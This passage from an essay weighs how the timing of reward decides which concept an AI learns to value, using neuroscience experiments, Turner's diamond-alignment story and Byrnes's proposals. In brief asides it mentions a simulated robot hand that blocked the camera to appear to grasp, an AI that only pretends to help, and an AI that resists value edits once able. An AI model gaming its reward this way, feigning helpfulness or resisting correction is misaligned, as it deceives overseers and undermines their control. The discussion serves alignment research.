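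A second control is to restrict which kinds of concept can gain value, but this is easier for raw sensory signals than for learned concepts. The designers could keep signals from the robot's microphones out of its value function, much as the nausea circuit seems to exclude sounds, and then the raw sound of the tone could not gain value. Evolution could use this method because taste reaches the brain along a known route. The designers cannot know in advance which neurons will represent learned concepts about a person, such as "she has what she needs" and "she looks pleased". The robot's idea of the tone, as opposed to its sound, would be just as hard to exclude.

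No experiment appears to have measured the time window for this kind of abstract thought. The human studies come closest, but they measured which choices people repeated, and that is better evidence about the actor than about the critic. The synaptic studies measured inputs that the experimenters themselves had activated.

Even if the designers chose the trace length, it wouldn't strictly limit how far back credit could go. In Zimmerman's mice, illness reactivated the representation of a flavour from half an hour earlier, and a robot with a good memory might respond to a reward by thinking back over what it had just done. Each thought it recalled would then be active close to the reward, no matter how long ago the thought first occurred.

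## Experiments that time reward to a chosen pattern of brain activity

In a closed-loop experiment, a computer monitors an animal's movements or brain activity and triggers a reward when it detects a pattern that the researchers have chosen. This lets the researchers control both when the reward comes and what is active in the animal's brain just before it, whereas they had little control over that activity in the experiments on delay. They can then measure whether the chosen pattern becomes more common, and whether similar or nearby patterns do too.

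### From one neuron to a pattern

Fetz (1969), in *Operant conditioning of cortical unit activity*, recorded single neurons in a part of the monkey cortex that controls movement. A monkey got a food pellet when the chosen neuron fired rapidly, and could usually hear or see a signal that tracked the neuron's firing rate. After several training sessions, monkeys could raise the firing rate of a newly chosen neuron by 50 to 500%.

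A monkey might increase a neuron's activity by finding a movement that involves the neuron and repeating it. The reward would then have reinforced the movement, and the neuron's activity would have increased only as a side effect. To separate the two, Fetz and Finocchio held a monkey's arm still in a cast and rewarded bursts of activity in a neuron, both with and without muscle activity (*Operant Conditioning of Specific Patterns of Neural and Muscular Activity*, 1971).

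Neurons that don't affect the reward can also change their firing. In *Operant control of precentral neurons* (1980), two monkeys earned rewards by controlling one neuron while the researchers also recorded a neuron on the other side of the brain. Both neurons changed their firing when the task began, but the unrewarded one showed no further significant change as the monkeys gained control of the rewarded one.

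In *Evidence for a neural law of effect*, Athalye, Santos and colleagues (2018) rewarded a pattern of activity across several neurons by stimulating dopamine neurons directly instead of giving food. They picked four to eight neurons in a mouse's motor cortex and divided them arbitrarily into two groups. The target pattern was a rise in the first group's activity together with a fall in the second group's. Every half second, a computer compared the groups and played one of seven tones, so the mouse could hear how close it was to the target. When the mouse reached the target, the target tone played for one second, and a laser began stimulating the mouse's dopamine neurons 1.5 seconds after the hit.

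The opposite pattern, which was equally common before training, triggered a different tone but no dopamine. Six control mice had the same training, but their dopamine neurons did not respond to the laser. Over four daily sessions, the ten mice with working stimulation came to produce the target pattern more often than expected from their spontaneous activity, and the control mice did not. Only five of the ten clearly came to prefer the target to the opposite pattern.

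Tones close to the target also became more common, so similar patterns received some of the credit. In the five successful mice, the chosen neurons became more coordinated with one another, while other neurons recorded at the same time did not. Athalye and colleagues found no overt movements that the stimulation had reinforced, but could not completely rule out very subtle ones.

The result is harder to interpret because the tone came between the pattern and the dopamine on every successful trial. Athalye and colleagues suggest that one part of the striatum acts as the actor and learns to produce the pattern, while another acts as the critic and learns the value of the tones. If they are right, the dopamine made the chosen pattern more frequent but gave value to the tone rather than to the pattern.

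### A chosen movement and its neighbours

The most detailed record of what else a reward reinforces comes from a study of movement. In *Dynamic behaviour restructuring mediates dopamine-dependent credit assignment*, Tang, Paixao and colleagues (2023) put motion sensors on the heads of mice and let them wander around an empty box. A program cut each mouse's movements into 300-millisecond pieces and sorted them into about 34 kinds, which differed, for example, in how upright the mouse was and which way it was turning.

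The researchers chose one kind of movement as the target. When the mouse made that movement, the computer took 35 to 55 milliseconds to signal a laser, which then stimulated the mouse's dopamine neurons for 600 milliseconds. The resulting burst of dopamine was similar to that from a drop of sugar water. The movement alone triggered the reward, so the mouse didn't have to press a lever or walk to a dish.

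In the 15 mice whose dopamine neurons responded to the laser, the target movement became more frequent after only 10 to 15 stimulations, but it didn't in ten control mice. When the researchers switched the reward to a very different movement, the new movement became more common and the old one returned to its original frequency. They then gave the same average number of stimulations at random times, and the mice made the new movement less often. Dopamine therefore had to follow the movement to sustain it.

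Early in training, movements similar to the target also became more frequent, and dissimilar ones became rarer. Detection errors can't explain this, because the computer triggered the laser for the wrong movement only about once in 98,000. Tang and colleagues suggest that similar movements use overlapping groups of neurons in the striatum, so dopamine that strengthens one movement also strengthens the others.

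Closeness in time to the stimulation mattered too. The researchers looked at transitions between movements that, before any training, had typically occurred just before or after the target movement. Early in training, transitions from up to 1.2 seconds before the stimulation became more common, as did those during it, even though the latter came after the target movement. Transitions that came after the stimulation had ended did not become more common. The analysis used 1.2-second windows, which are too coarse to show whether credit peaks a fraction of a second before the dopamine, as the experiments on brain slices suggest.

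For the household robot, a long reward could therefore do harm even if it began at exactly the right moment. If the reward started with the thought "she has what she needs" and lasted two seconds, the robot would still be receiving it when it noticed the pleased look.

As training went on, the credit narrowed to fewer movements. Those most similar to the target mostly stayed more frequent than before, but many moderately similar ones became more frequent and then fell back. By the later sessions, the mice made the target movement more than any other. A movement's similarity to the target and how close in time to it the movement usually occurred predicted changes in its frequency better together than separately.

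The error-correcting rule from the recency account can produce this rise and fall. Suppose the target movement and a similar one each have two features, one of them shared. The mouse makes the two movements in turn, earning a reward of 1 for the target and nothing for the other. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first reward adds 0.1 to both features of the target. The shared feature makes the similar movement worth 0.1. When the mouse makes that movement and gets no reward, the error is negative, so both of the movement's features lose a little value. After five rounds, the target is worth 0.61 and the similar movement 0.17. After twenty, they are worth 0.94 and 0.05.

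The correction works only because the mouse sometimes makes the similar movement without the target and gets no reward. In ordinary handovers, the robot's three thoughts always occur together, so it never encounters such a case.

Tang and colleagues also tested rewards that depended on a movement made several seconds earlier. The laser now came on only if the mouse made one chosen movement and then, at any later time, another. Before training, the two were usually 2 to 10 seconds apart, with other movements in between. Fourteen of 15 mice learned the sequence, but those that started with longer gaps needed more sessions.

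In the slow learners, credit first narrowed to the later movement, which came just before the dopamine. Meanwhile, the gap between the two movements shrank. When it fell below about 2 to 4 seconds, the mice often began to perform the sequence much more frequently, and credit narrowed to the earlier movement as well. A trace lasting a few seconds explains this dependence on the gap more directly than value passed back along a chain of movements. Passing value back would also teach the later movement first, but it would be hard here because the movements in between varied from one occasion to the next.

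A second experiment on movements, reported in *Spontaneous behaviour is structured by reinforcement without explicit reward*, used an even shorter reward. A 250-millisecond laser pulse followed a chosen movement 75% of the times a computer detected it. According to a 2025 review, *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine*, the mice made the movement more often, and the increase outlasted the stimulation.

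Both experiments measured how often mice performed certain behaviours, so they are evidence about the actor more than the critic. Tang and colleagues point out that a mouse in an empty box has a limited range of behaviour. A thinking robot would have far more neighbouring thoughts that the reward could affect.

### Patterns people don't know they are producing

Researchers have also rewarded patterns of activity in human brains, using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). The scanner measures changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue called voxels, each containing a very large number of neurons. Researchers train a program called a decoder to recognize the pattern of activity across voxels that is typical when a person sees a certain thing. In decoded neurofeedback, the person then lies in the scanner without seeing that thing and gets a reward for producing a similar pattern.

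In *Perceptual Learning Incepted by Decoded fMRI Neurofeedback Without Stimulus Presentation* (2011), Shibata, Watanabe and colleagues trained a decoder on activity in the early visual cortex while ten people looked at striped patches tilted at three different angles. They chose one angle as each person's target. Without showing any more stripes, they asked participants to "somehow regulate activity" at the back of the brain to make a green disc as large as possible. The disc appeared six seconds later, and its size depended on how closely the activity resembled the pattern for the target angle. Participants knew that larger discs would earn them more money, but not what determined the size.

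In the first 30 trials, the participants' activity resembled the target pattern no more than chance would predict, but they improved within the first day. After five or ten days of training, they were better at recognising the target angle but not the other two. The improvement was statistically significant at only one of the four levels of visual noise tested. It was larger in people who had produced more of the target pattern in total. Six other people who took the tests without the training did not improve.

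None of the participants guessed what the disc measured. When the researchers told them that it had tracked one of the three angles, they did no better than chance at picking the right one. Activity in other brain regions predicted less than 5% of the variation in how well the visual cortex matched the target, which suggests that the training had little effect on how those regions represented the angle. The researchers measured perception but didn't test whether participants had come to like the target angle.

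Huang (2016), in *Hebbian Plasticity for Improving Perceptual Decisions*, questioned what the training had reinforced. Many states of the neurons can produce the same pattern of voxels. Some of those states may have nothing to do with stripes, which might explain why the participants didn't see any. Huang was also puzzled that they had learned so quickly, given how many patterns they could have tried.

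Shibata, Sasaki and colleagues, in *Response to Comment on "Perceptual Learning Incepted by Decoded fMRI Neurofeedback Without Stimulus Presentation"*, gave a good explanation of how participants could learn so quickly. The decoder used 239 voxels on average, which would give too many combinations to search in 100 trials if each voxel could go up or down independently. But the voxels tended to change together, and ten underlying patterns accounted for about 60% of the variation, compared with about 4% if the voxels had been independent. The participants therefore had far fewer possibilities to explore than Huang had assumed.

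Their answer about unrelated brain states is less complete. They argue that perception could have improved only if the training affected neurons that represent angles. This shows that some of the rewarded states involved those neurons, but states that did not involve them could also have earned rewards.

The delay before feedback is another problem, since blood flow responds to brain activity several seconds late. In *A double-blind trial of decoded neurofeedback intervention for specific phobias* (Cushing, Lau and colleagues, 2024), participants had six seconds to change their brain activity, and the disc appeared four seconds after that period ended. Any given moment of activity therefore came 4 to 10 seconds before the feedback. By comparison, Yamaguchi's mice couldn't learn about a tone that came just two seconds before water.

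People may be able to learn this way because they can hold a state for several seconds, remember what they tried, and practise. Shibata's participants did about 790 trials in five days or 1,640 in ten. *Self-regulation strategy, feedback timing and hemodynamic properties modulate learning* reports simulations of a visual cortex with 1,000 voxels, in which learning depended on the learner's strategy, the timing of the feedback, and the blood-flow response.

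### Rewarding the pattern for a feared animal

Changing someone's fear is closer to changing value than changing their perception is. Taschereau-Dumouchel, Cortese and colleagues (2018), in *Towards an unconscious neural reinforcement intervention for common fears*, paid people for producing the brain pattern that corresponds to an animal they feared, such as a snake. The participants did not know they were producing this pattern. Their bodily responses to the animal weakened, but they still rated it just as frightening as before.

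Cushing and colleagues tested the method on people with diagnosed phobias of at least two animals. They built the decoder from brain scans of 22 people without phobias, who had viewed 3,600 images from 40 categories, so that participants would not have to see the animals they feared at this stage. They then mapped the patterns from these scans onto each participant's brain. A computer chose one of the feared animals as the target and another as the control, and neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which was which.

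After one, three or five sessions, the amygdala, a region involved in fear, responded less to pictures of the target animal, but its response to the control animal did not fall. The researchers had planned to test 30 people but could analyse only 18, because the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted recruitment until their funding ran out. That was too few to tell whether more sessions worked better. A test of how strongly the animals captured attention gave mixed results.

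It isn't clear that reward caused the drop in fear. The target animal's pattern was active more often than the control animal's, and it also earned more reward. Fear usually weakens when someone repeatedly meets a feared thing and nothing bad happens, which is how ordinary exposure therapy works. Repeatedly activating the pattern might have the same effect without any reward. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need people to produce the pattern equally often without being paid.

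Participants said that during the task they thought about family, friends or riding rollercoasters, did mental arithmetic, or imagined the disc getting bigger. None of them mentioned the target animal or the control animal. Any of these thoughts could have been active when the rewarded pattern appeared, and under the recency rule they would also get some credit. The trial wasn't designed to test whether participants grew fonder of the things they had thought about.

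The evidence for this method comes from a few laboratories. *The DecNef collection, fMRI data from closed-loop decoded neurofeedback experiments* combines five studies with just over 60 participants and calls the underlying mechanism "rather elusive". A larger phobia trial, UCLA's *Unconscious Reduction of Fear Through Decoded Neuro-reinforcement*, may help. It is designed to measure both whether people approach or avoid the animal they fear and how their amygdala responds, and to test them again four weeks later. The trial directory PlainTrial lists a target of 60 participants and an estimated completion date of September 2026.

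### Marking an act for a later reward

When a trainer can't reward an animal quickly, doing something else at the right moment can help it learn. In 1979 Lieberman, McIntosh and Thomas let rats choose between the two arms of a maze. Immediately after each choice, an experimenter picked the rat up and moved it elsewhere for a minute. The rat then went back to the start, where it got food if it had chosen correctly. Edgar (1984) recounts in *Marking in a Visual Operant Discrimination in Pigeons* that the rats learned very well despite the delay.

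In another experiment the delay was two minutes, and some rats got a two-second light or burst of noise after choosing instead of being picked up. Rats that got the light, the noise or handling all learned, and rats that got none of these did not. The light and the noise worked better than handling. Lieberman and colleagues called the effect marking. In their explanation, a surprising event makes the rat look back over what it has just done, which strengthens its memory of the choice. When food comes later, the rat looks back again and is more likely to recall the marked choice.

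The marker came after wrong choices as well as right ones, so it can't have worked by making the right choice more attractive. Rats also learned significantly more slowly when the marker came 30 seconds after the choice than when it came promptly, which would be hard to explain if it merely made them more alert.

In a 1983 follow-up, a noise just before the choice worked as well as one just after it, which complicated the memory explanation. The earlier noise may have drawn the rats' attention to the black or white arm they were about to enter. The researchers then painted both arms grey and left only the doors black and white, so that a rat already in an arm had nothing useful to attend to. A marker after the choice still helped, as the memory explanation predicts. Edgar found no benefit from marking in eight experiments with pigeons, but a benefit did appear in three more, in which nothing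 signalled the start of a trial.

An animal trainer's clicker resembles the marker in the maze but works partly through a different mechanism. The trainer first gives the dog food after each click until the dog learns to expect it. Then the trainer clicks the moment the dog sits and gives it food a few seconds later. The click gives sitting credit before the food arrives, just as a light that stays on until food comes can give credit to a lever press. The click may also mark the act in memory, but unlike the marker in the maze, it comes only after the right act.

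The clicker solves the problem of delay by giving the dog something else to value, the click, much as the robot may come to value its reward tone. A marker that follows both success and failure predicts reward less well, so it should gain less value. But such a marker works only if the learner looks back at the right thing. If a flash of light made the robot review the last few seconds, it might recall the pleased look as readily as the thought that she has what she needs.

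### Detecting a concept and not its companions

Most of the patterns in these experiments corresponded to movements or sights, which are easier to identify than an idea such as "she has what she needs". A few experiments come closer to concepts. In *Unconscious Manipulation of Conceptual Representations with Decoded Neurofeedback Impacts Search Behavior*, people learned to produce patterns like those for seeing dogs, again without knowing it, and the training affected how they later searched for things. The paper notes that earlier research on unconscious learning is controversial and includes failed replications.

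*Selective visual attention to drive cognitive brain–machine interfaces* describes an experiment on twelve patients who had electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. Each patient saw two overlaid pictures and tried to make one clearer by concentrating on what it showed. A computer made that picture clearer or fainter depending on the firing of four neurons. The experiment shows that a computer can track some concepts in a person's brain activity from moment to moment. But the patients knew which picture to think about, and the researchers did not test whether the patients came to value its subject more.

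The robot's designers could record every unit in its world model, whereas these researchers could record only a handful of neurons or a few hundred voxels. The designers would still need examples to train a decoder. If they used ordinary handovers, a decoder that detected "she looks pleased" would score almost as well as one that detected "she has what she needs", because the two thoughts occur within a second of each other every time. If they ended up with the first decoder, promptly rewarding its output would give value to the thought that she looks pleased.

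## Whether designers could time reward to land on the intended concept

In the glass-of-water example, the reward reaches the robot two seconds after the thought "she has what she needs". Designers could try to remove that delay. For instance, a sensor in the robot's hand could detect when the person takes the glass and send the reward at 0 s, with no tone.

Under the recency rule, the intended concept would then get all the credit it otherwise shares with the pleased look and the tone, because neither has happened yet. Practice wouldn't undo this, since temporal-difference learning passes value back only to earlier thoughts, such as "she is thirsty".

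A small timing error can still give most of the credit to the wrong thought. If the reward comes one second late and the trace decay (d) is 0.5, the intended concept's trace has halved while the trace for "she looks pleased" is at full strength, so the intended concept gets only a third of the credit the two share. Overlapping thoughts reduce the intended concept's share even when the reward is on time. If the robot already expects a smile as it lets go of the glass, so that "she looks pleased" is 40% active at 0 s, the intended concept gets 1 ÷ 1.4, or about 71%, of the credit.

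A reward that comes too early is worse than one that comes too late, because the intended concept has not yet left a trace. Suppose the sensor is equally likely to fire a second early, on time or a second late, and the robot has had one new thought every second for a long time. With a d of 0.5, the intended concept gets 25% of all the credit on average and the pleased look gets 17%. If the designers aim for the sensor to fire a second later to avoid early rewards, the share for the intended concept rises to 29%, but the share for the pleased look rises to 25%.

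### Rewarding an agent beside a diamond

Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) is the fullest story of how well-placed reward could instil a chosen value. Turner, who co-developed shard theory, picked diamonds because making them is a much simpler goal than human values but still a test of whether designers can give an AI an aim of their choosing. An AI that killed everyone would count as a success in this story if it went on to make plenty of diamonds.

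The AI in the story learns to predict large amounts of data and to imitate people before it receives any reward. Some of those people walk towards diamonds because they want them, so the AI already has a concept of a diamond. The designers then put it in a robot body and reward it for approaching one. The robot can see the diamond when it gets the reward, so the concept is strongly active, and Turner expects the reward to strengthen something like "if there is a diamond nearby, approach it".

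When the robot is rewarded for approaching a diamond, the object in front of it is also a gem, a shiny thing and a small object. The designers therefore replace the diamond with a sapphire, five chairs or a shiny white object that isn't a diamond, and penalise the robot for approaching. They could also inspect the network and choose the objects so that only its diamond concept distinguishes the rewarded cases from the others. Turner passes on a suggestion to put a sign saying "diamond" under the diamond, so that the concept becomes more active and gets more of the credit. The robot then moves on to harder tasks, such as mazes and chess games, and is rewarded near a diamond at the end of each.

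The order of events matters as much as the moment of reward. Turner wants the diamond value to form before the robot knows that anyone is training it, when it can't yet behave well just to protect some other goal. He expects it to develop some desire for reward later, but a weaker one. He also thinks rare mistakes by the trainers would be harmless. An accidental reward, for example, might slightly strengthen a habit of turning round near walls.

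Turner's training method, policy gradient, adjusts the actor directly and doesn't need a critic. His story is therefore mainly about how a tendency to approach diamonds forms. He further predicts that this tendency would grow into a value that guides new plans. He offers the whole story as a plausible template, and thinks general AI is more likely to come from language models.

### Labelling videos second by second

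No simple sensor can recognise a person's wellbeing the way a camera can recognise a diamond. Byrnes has suggested what he calls "a lousy way" to identify such a concept in an AI, with more than zero chance of working. People label many online videos second by second, marking the moments that show human flourishing or in which somebody says the words "human flourishing". As the AI watches the videos, the labels train a Thought Assessor. The assessor should come to respond most strongly to the AI's concept of human flourishing, because that concept tends to be active when the labels arrive. The designers can then reward the AI's thoughts according to how strongly they activate the assessor.

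In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like AGI* (2023), Byrnes describes a variant that doesn't use reward. The designers find the neurons that are active when someone in a video says the words, and edit the value function to give those neurons a very high value. He compares this to a person who becomes devoted to the moon after hearing their hero declare that it is wonderful. They might collect moon-themed cards, sign up for a lunar mission and oppose any villain who planned to blow the moon up, because the moon is part of each of those thoughts.

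Either version replaces the problem of rewarding the right moment with that of labelling it. Labelling is easier in one respect, because a labeller can replay a video and correct a late mark, whereas a late reward in real life has already changed the learner.

The method suits some concepts better than others. Byrnes considered aiming for "I am being helpful" and noted that the label would have to arrive while the AI was sincerely trying to help. An AI that was only pretending would behave the same way, so the labellers wouldn't know when to apply the label. The edit also has to come at the right stage of training, after the AI has learned what human flourishing is and before it is able and willing to resist. Byrnes hopes there will be such a period.

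### What the designers can adjust, and what it costs

The moment of delivery is only one of the things that designers of a brain-like AI could control.

| What the designers do | Effect in the water example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Send the reward at 0 s | the pleased look and the tone come too late to share the credit | needs a sensor that recognises the event as it happens |
| Shorten the traces, from a d of 0.5 to 0.1 | a punctual reward gives the intended concept 90% of all credit, up from 50% | if the reward is a second late, the share is 9%, down from 25% |
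| Mark the moment with a flash | the robot may recall what it was thinking when a later reward arrives | it may recall the wrong thought, or come to value the flash |
| Pause learning after 0 s | later thoughts gain no value | the robot can't correct other mistakes during the pause |
| Teach the intended concept first | the reward is no longer surprising, so the tone gains little | a wrong concept that came first would have the same protection |

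The designers would have to stop new traces from forming while leaving the old one in place, because if they stopped all learning at 0 s, a reward at 2 s would teach the robot nothing. With a d of 0.5, the trace of "she has what she needs" would fall to 0.25 by the time the reward came. At a learning rate of 0.1, that thought would gain 0.025 per handover and the later thoughts would gain nothing. If the designers also froze the old trace, the thought would gain 0.1. But they would need to know when the robot was having the thought. A robot that learned only around handovers would also keep any liking for smiles it had picked up elsewhere, because it would never learn that a smile at a joke brings no reward.

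Teaching one concept first works because a learner corrects only the error that remains. Suppose the robot has had twenty rewards at 0 s with no tone, so that "she has what she needs" is worth 0.88. The designers then add a tone that sounds while this thought is still active. Only 0.12 of error is left to split between the two, so the tone ends up with a value of 0.06. If the tone had been there from the start, each would have ended up with 0.5. This effect, which psychologists call blocking, could also work against the designers. If the robot already valued smiles at 0.9 and the people who took the glass were smiling, the intended concept would gain only 0.05.

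Byrnes thinks that timing and limits on which concepts can get credit might keep an AI's desire for reward itself weak, but he doubts that they could prevent it entirely. To prevent it entirely, he imagines finding the AI's concept of reward and manually disconnecting it from the Thought Assessors. A reader suggested never feeding the reward signal into the world model, but admitted that this would fail if the AI learned to read its own memory.

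### Allowing for a trainer's reaction time

A human trainer can see whether someone has what she needs, but takes a moment to react. Researchers who train machines with live human feedback have worked on this delay for years. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), Knox and Stone presented TAMER, in which a person watches an agent and gives it positive or negative signals, which are its only reward. The agent learns to predict these signals and picks the action it expects the trainer to like best. It doesn't add up future rewards, because the trainer is supposed to have considered the consequences already.

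TAMER handles the delay by estimating how likely each reaction time is, as *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains, and spreading each signal over earlier moments according to those probabilities. Suppose the robot's trainer takes one second to react 20% of the time, two seconds 60% of the time and three seconds the remaining 20%. If a signal arrives at 2 s, the method gives 60% of the credit to "she has what she needs", 20% to the pleased look, 20% to whatever the robot was thinking a second before the handover, and none to the tone. A fading trace with a d of 0.5 would give the intended concept 12.5%. TAMER's method works only if the estimate is accurate, as *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) also notes.

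A more recent system, *GUIDE* (2024), collects a score at every step from the position of the trainer's mouse. It assumes the same constant delay in all its studies, even though earlier researchers disagreed about how long the delay is. This is simpler, but a wrong guess shifts all the credit to the wrong moment. If the system assumed one second and the trainer took two, all the credit would go to the pleased look.

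Trainers also change their standards. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, used scores that 50 people gave while watching agents play three games, and found that similar behaviour could get very different scores. They think people reward exploration early on and expect results later. Their method therefore compares only moments within the same five seconds and treats nearly equal scores as ties. Ten consecutive scores give 45 comparisons, which the system uses to learn how to reward the agent once the trainer has left. In the more complex games, combining many trainers' judgements this way worked better than a reward designed by experts. The method wouldn't correct for slow reactions, however, because a trainer who is always two seconds late is late for both moments being compared.

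In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) studied a related problem in robots that learn by imitation. An expert watches the robot and takes over when it makes a mistake. If the expert waits until a car is about to hit a tree, the car learns to avoid trees but not to stay on the road. With equal amounts of data, a simulated humanoid scored 4,165 on average after prompt takeovers and 3,343 after late ones.

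Comparing many episodes located driving mistakes better than using any fixed window of time. Blaming all 30 steps before the expert took over worked poorly because some of those steps were fine. Zhu and colleagues instead asked the expert afterwards to rate how late each takeover had been, from one to four. Their program then compared stretches of driving that led to takeovers with stretches that did not, and learned which actions to avoid. On a simulated motorway, 34% of its runs ended with the car crashing or leaving the road, compared with at least 83% for the other methods. The improvement was smaller at a roundabout and a junction.

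All these systems assign credit to situations and actions. The robot's designers could use them to work out which second a trainer was reacting to, but not which of the robot's thoughts during that second should gain value.

### Moving reward without changing the best plan

Designers who move a reward earlier may change which behavior earns the most reward. In the 1990s, researchers training a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal rewarded it for getting closer. The program learned to ride in small circles near the start, because it was not penalized for moving away. An agent rewarded for approaching diamonds could similarly earn reward by stepping back and forth.

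Extra reward that guides learning is called shaping. In animal training, as Knox and Stone (2010) note in *Training a Tetris Agent via Interactive Shaping*, the word means reinforcing better and better approximations of a behaviour. Reinforcement learning researchers more often use it for adding a training signal to the reward that a task already provides. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one form of extra reward never changes which policy is best. The designers give every situation a number, called its potential, and the learner receives this amount as it moves from one situation to the next:

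extra reward = (discount × potential of the next situation) − potential of the current situation

The learner loses on the way out whatever reward it gained on the way in, so with no discount, going in circles gives it no net reward.

In the water example, the designers could use this method to shift the reward from the tone to the handover. They could set the potential to 0 at the handover, 1 during the smile and the tone, and 0 afterwards, with no discount. The last column of the table gives the value a TD learner would then settle on for the thought that goes with each situation.

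| Thought | Potential | Original reward | Extra reward | Value in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "She has what she needs" | 0 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| "She looks pleased" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "The reward tone is sounding" | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Without the extra reward, all three thoughts end up with a value of 1. Adding it puts all the value on the intended concept and doesn't change the best policy.

The proof applies equally to a worse result. If the designers set the potential to 1 for the first two situations and 0 for the tone, all the value moves to the tone, but the best policy stays the same. The theorem is about which behaviour earns the most in the situations that the reward covers. It doesn't determine what a learner comes to value along the way, and a brain-like AI would use those values to judge plans it had never tried.

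### Thoughts that always occur together

Designers can't use timing to separate two concepts that are always active together. Turner suggests arranging cases where only one of them is present. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for approaching a shiny diamond and −1 for approaching a shiny piece of glass. A simple error-correcting learner eventually gives "diamond" a value of 2 and "shiny" a value of −1. This separates the two concepts, but it also gives the robot an unintended dislike of shiny things. Similarly, if the "diamond" sign appears only under diamonds, the robot may learn to look for the sign, so the designers should sometimes put it under a sapphire.

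The household robot's designers could reward it when the person takes her medicine with a frown, and withhold reward when she merely smiles at a joke. They could also reward it when somebody else brings her the water. If the robot always brought the water itself, the thought "I am handing her something" would be active at every reward. One critic had a similar worry about Turner's robot, that it would want to be near diamonds without caring whether more of them existed.

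Another commenter doubted that the diamond concept would win even with good contrasts. One step of training strengthens every input that contributed to the rewarded behaviour, and a very large network might keep many explanations of its rewards instead of settling on one. Turner's story requires a concept that succeeds early to grow stronger and weaken its rivals, and the commenter thought it too good to be true that learning would have exactly the property designers need. Turner replied that this was no reason to think it false, since effective learning may well have useful properties, as it seems to in some people, but experiments are still needed to settle the question.

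It is much harder for the designers to separate "the person has what she needs" from "the designers think the person has what she needs." They can reward the robot only when their sensor or a human trainer registers that she has what she needs, so the two concepts differ only when the sensor or trainer is wrong. In those cases, the designers reward the robot according to what they mistakenly think.

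### When the labels are wrong

Critics of the diamond story argued that if trainers sometimes reward the wrong thing, a concept that matches the trainers' judgements will predict reward better than the concept of a diamond will. In one well-known case, people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, and it learned to place itself between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping.

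Turner answered that early in training his robot has a concept of a diamond but not of the people judging it. Humans don't discover their own reward circuits just by receiving rewards either. The critic replied that the robot doesn't need to understand the whole process, because it can exploit any simple pattern in the mistakes.

A small example suggests how much the kind of mistake matters. Out of every 100 objects that a robot approaches, 50 are cut diamonds, 5 are pieces of cut glass that the trainers mistake for diamonds, and 45 are unrelated things that earn nothing. The robot learns one weight for "diamond" and one for "looks like a cut diamond", with a learning rate of 0.1. If one piece of glass follows every ten diamonds, then after 100 objects the weight is 0.41 for "diamond" and 0.64 for "looks like a cut diamond". After 1,000 objects, the weights are 0.04 and 0.96. If the trainers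 had instead made their five mistakes on unrelated objects chosen at random, no weight would have shifted from "diamond" to "looks like a cut diamond".

Turner's tolerance for slips is therefore reasonable when they are random, but a consistent mistake can come to dominate the learned value even when it is rare. He imagined between 50 and 1,000 trials at this stage. In the example, 50 trials would produce a mixed value and 1,000 an almost entirely wrong one. Quintin Pope expected a real network to keep a mixture of slightly different ideas of a diamond, which might lead to a preference for polished stones over rough ones. The equivalent for the household robot would be a preference for help that looks helpful.

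### What else the training rewards

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that rewarding an agent when it is near diamonds produces only a simple machine that steers towards them. To make it intelligent, he argued, the designers have to give it problems that require thought, and the rewards for solving them will also strengthen goals such as understanding the world or using memory well.

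In Turner's story, a diamond is present at every reward, while any given skill is useful only in some tasks. Suppose there are twenty equally common kinds of task, each with its own skill. If the skill and the diamond are both active when the reward comes, a simple learner that starts from zero ends up valuing diamonds at about 0.95 and each skill at about 0.05.

But some habits of thought help in every task. If "finding out more" is also active at every reward, it ends up with the same value as the diamond, about 0.49 each, and the individual skills get about 0.02. Teaching the diamond value first would reduce the value that "finding out more" gains, through blocking, though temporal-difference learning would still pass value back to anything that reliably led to diamonds. Turner accepts that his AI would also come to value power, games, human approval and reward to some extent, and needs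 only the diamond value to be the strongest. Soares doubts that this is enough, because a strong preference doesn't always win when an intelligent agent reflects on its conflicting values.

Byrnes's plan faces the same difficulty. He considered setting every value except that of human flourishing to zero, so that nothing could compete with it. An AI like that might not recharge its battery, because the thought of recharging would have no appeal until the AI had worked out the connection to human flourishing. He therefore suggests letting the old values fade gradually while useful steps gain new value from the flourishing they lead to. He concedes that the AI might end up preferring the steps to human flourishing itself.

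### The words and what they refer to

When a character in a video says "human flourishing", the AI may be thinking about human flourishing. It is certainly also processing the sound of a person saying those words, and perhaps the fact that this is a video. Even if the reward were perfectly timed, all three would be active together. Byrnes raises this objection to his own plan and calls it "a potential failure mode".

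Byrnes proposes checking the candidate concept before giving it any value, by studying when its neurons are active and what they connect to. The labellers could separate the words from what they refer to by including silent scenes of people living well, and scenes in which somebody says the words bitterly in the middle of a disaster. This would not separate real lives from filmed ones, and Byrnes thinks it particularly important that the AI regard the real world as real and the videos as not. To learn this, the AI may need a robot body and some training outside the videos, which could put its developers at a disadvantage against competitors who skip that step.

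## Whether value stays on the concept where it was first placed

Suppose the household robot's first rewards give all their value to the thought "she has what she needs", as the designers intended. The robot may go on receiving rewards for years, and any of them could change what it values.

Byrnes (2021), in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, argues that the first concept to predict a reward well tends to keep the credit. He calls this "finders keepers" and relates it to blocking, in which an accurate prediction leaves no error from which a later concept could gain value. In his example, children learn early that eating candy feels good. When they are older, they may learn that certain brain signals accompany the good feeling. These signals predict the reward as well as the candy does, but learning about them doesn't make anyone want them.

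Experiments on blocking support the general principle, but they mostly used simple cues such as lights and noises. The claim that a learner's idea of its own reward would be blocked in the same way is based on analogy.

Some values may persist because the predictions behind them confirm themselves. A person can meet thousands of harmless spiders and still be afraid of them. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander calls this kind of stuck expectation a trapped prior. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes (2025) explains it using his Thought Assessors. When an assessor predicts alarm, the prediction sets off the alarm, which then counts as the correct answer, so there may be no error to correct. The robot's values would not persist in this way, because its reward comes from a sensor that can contradict its predictions.

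### When the reward and the concept disagree

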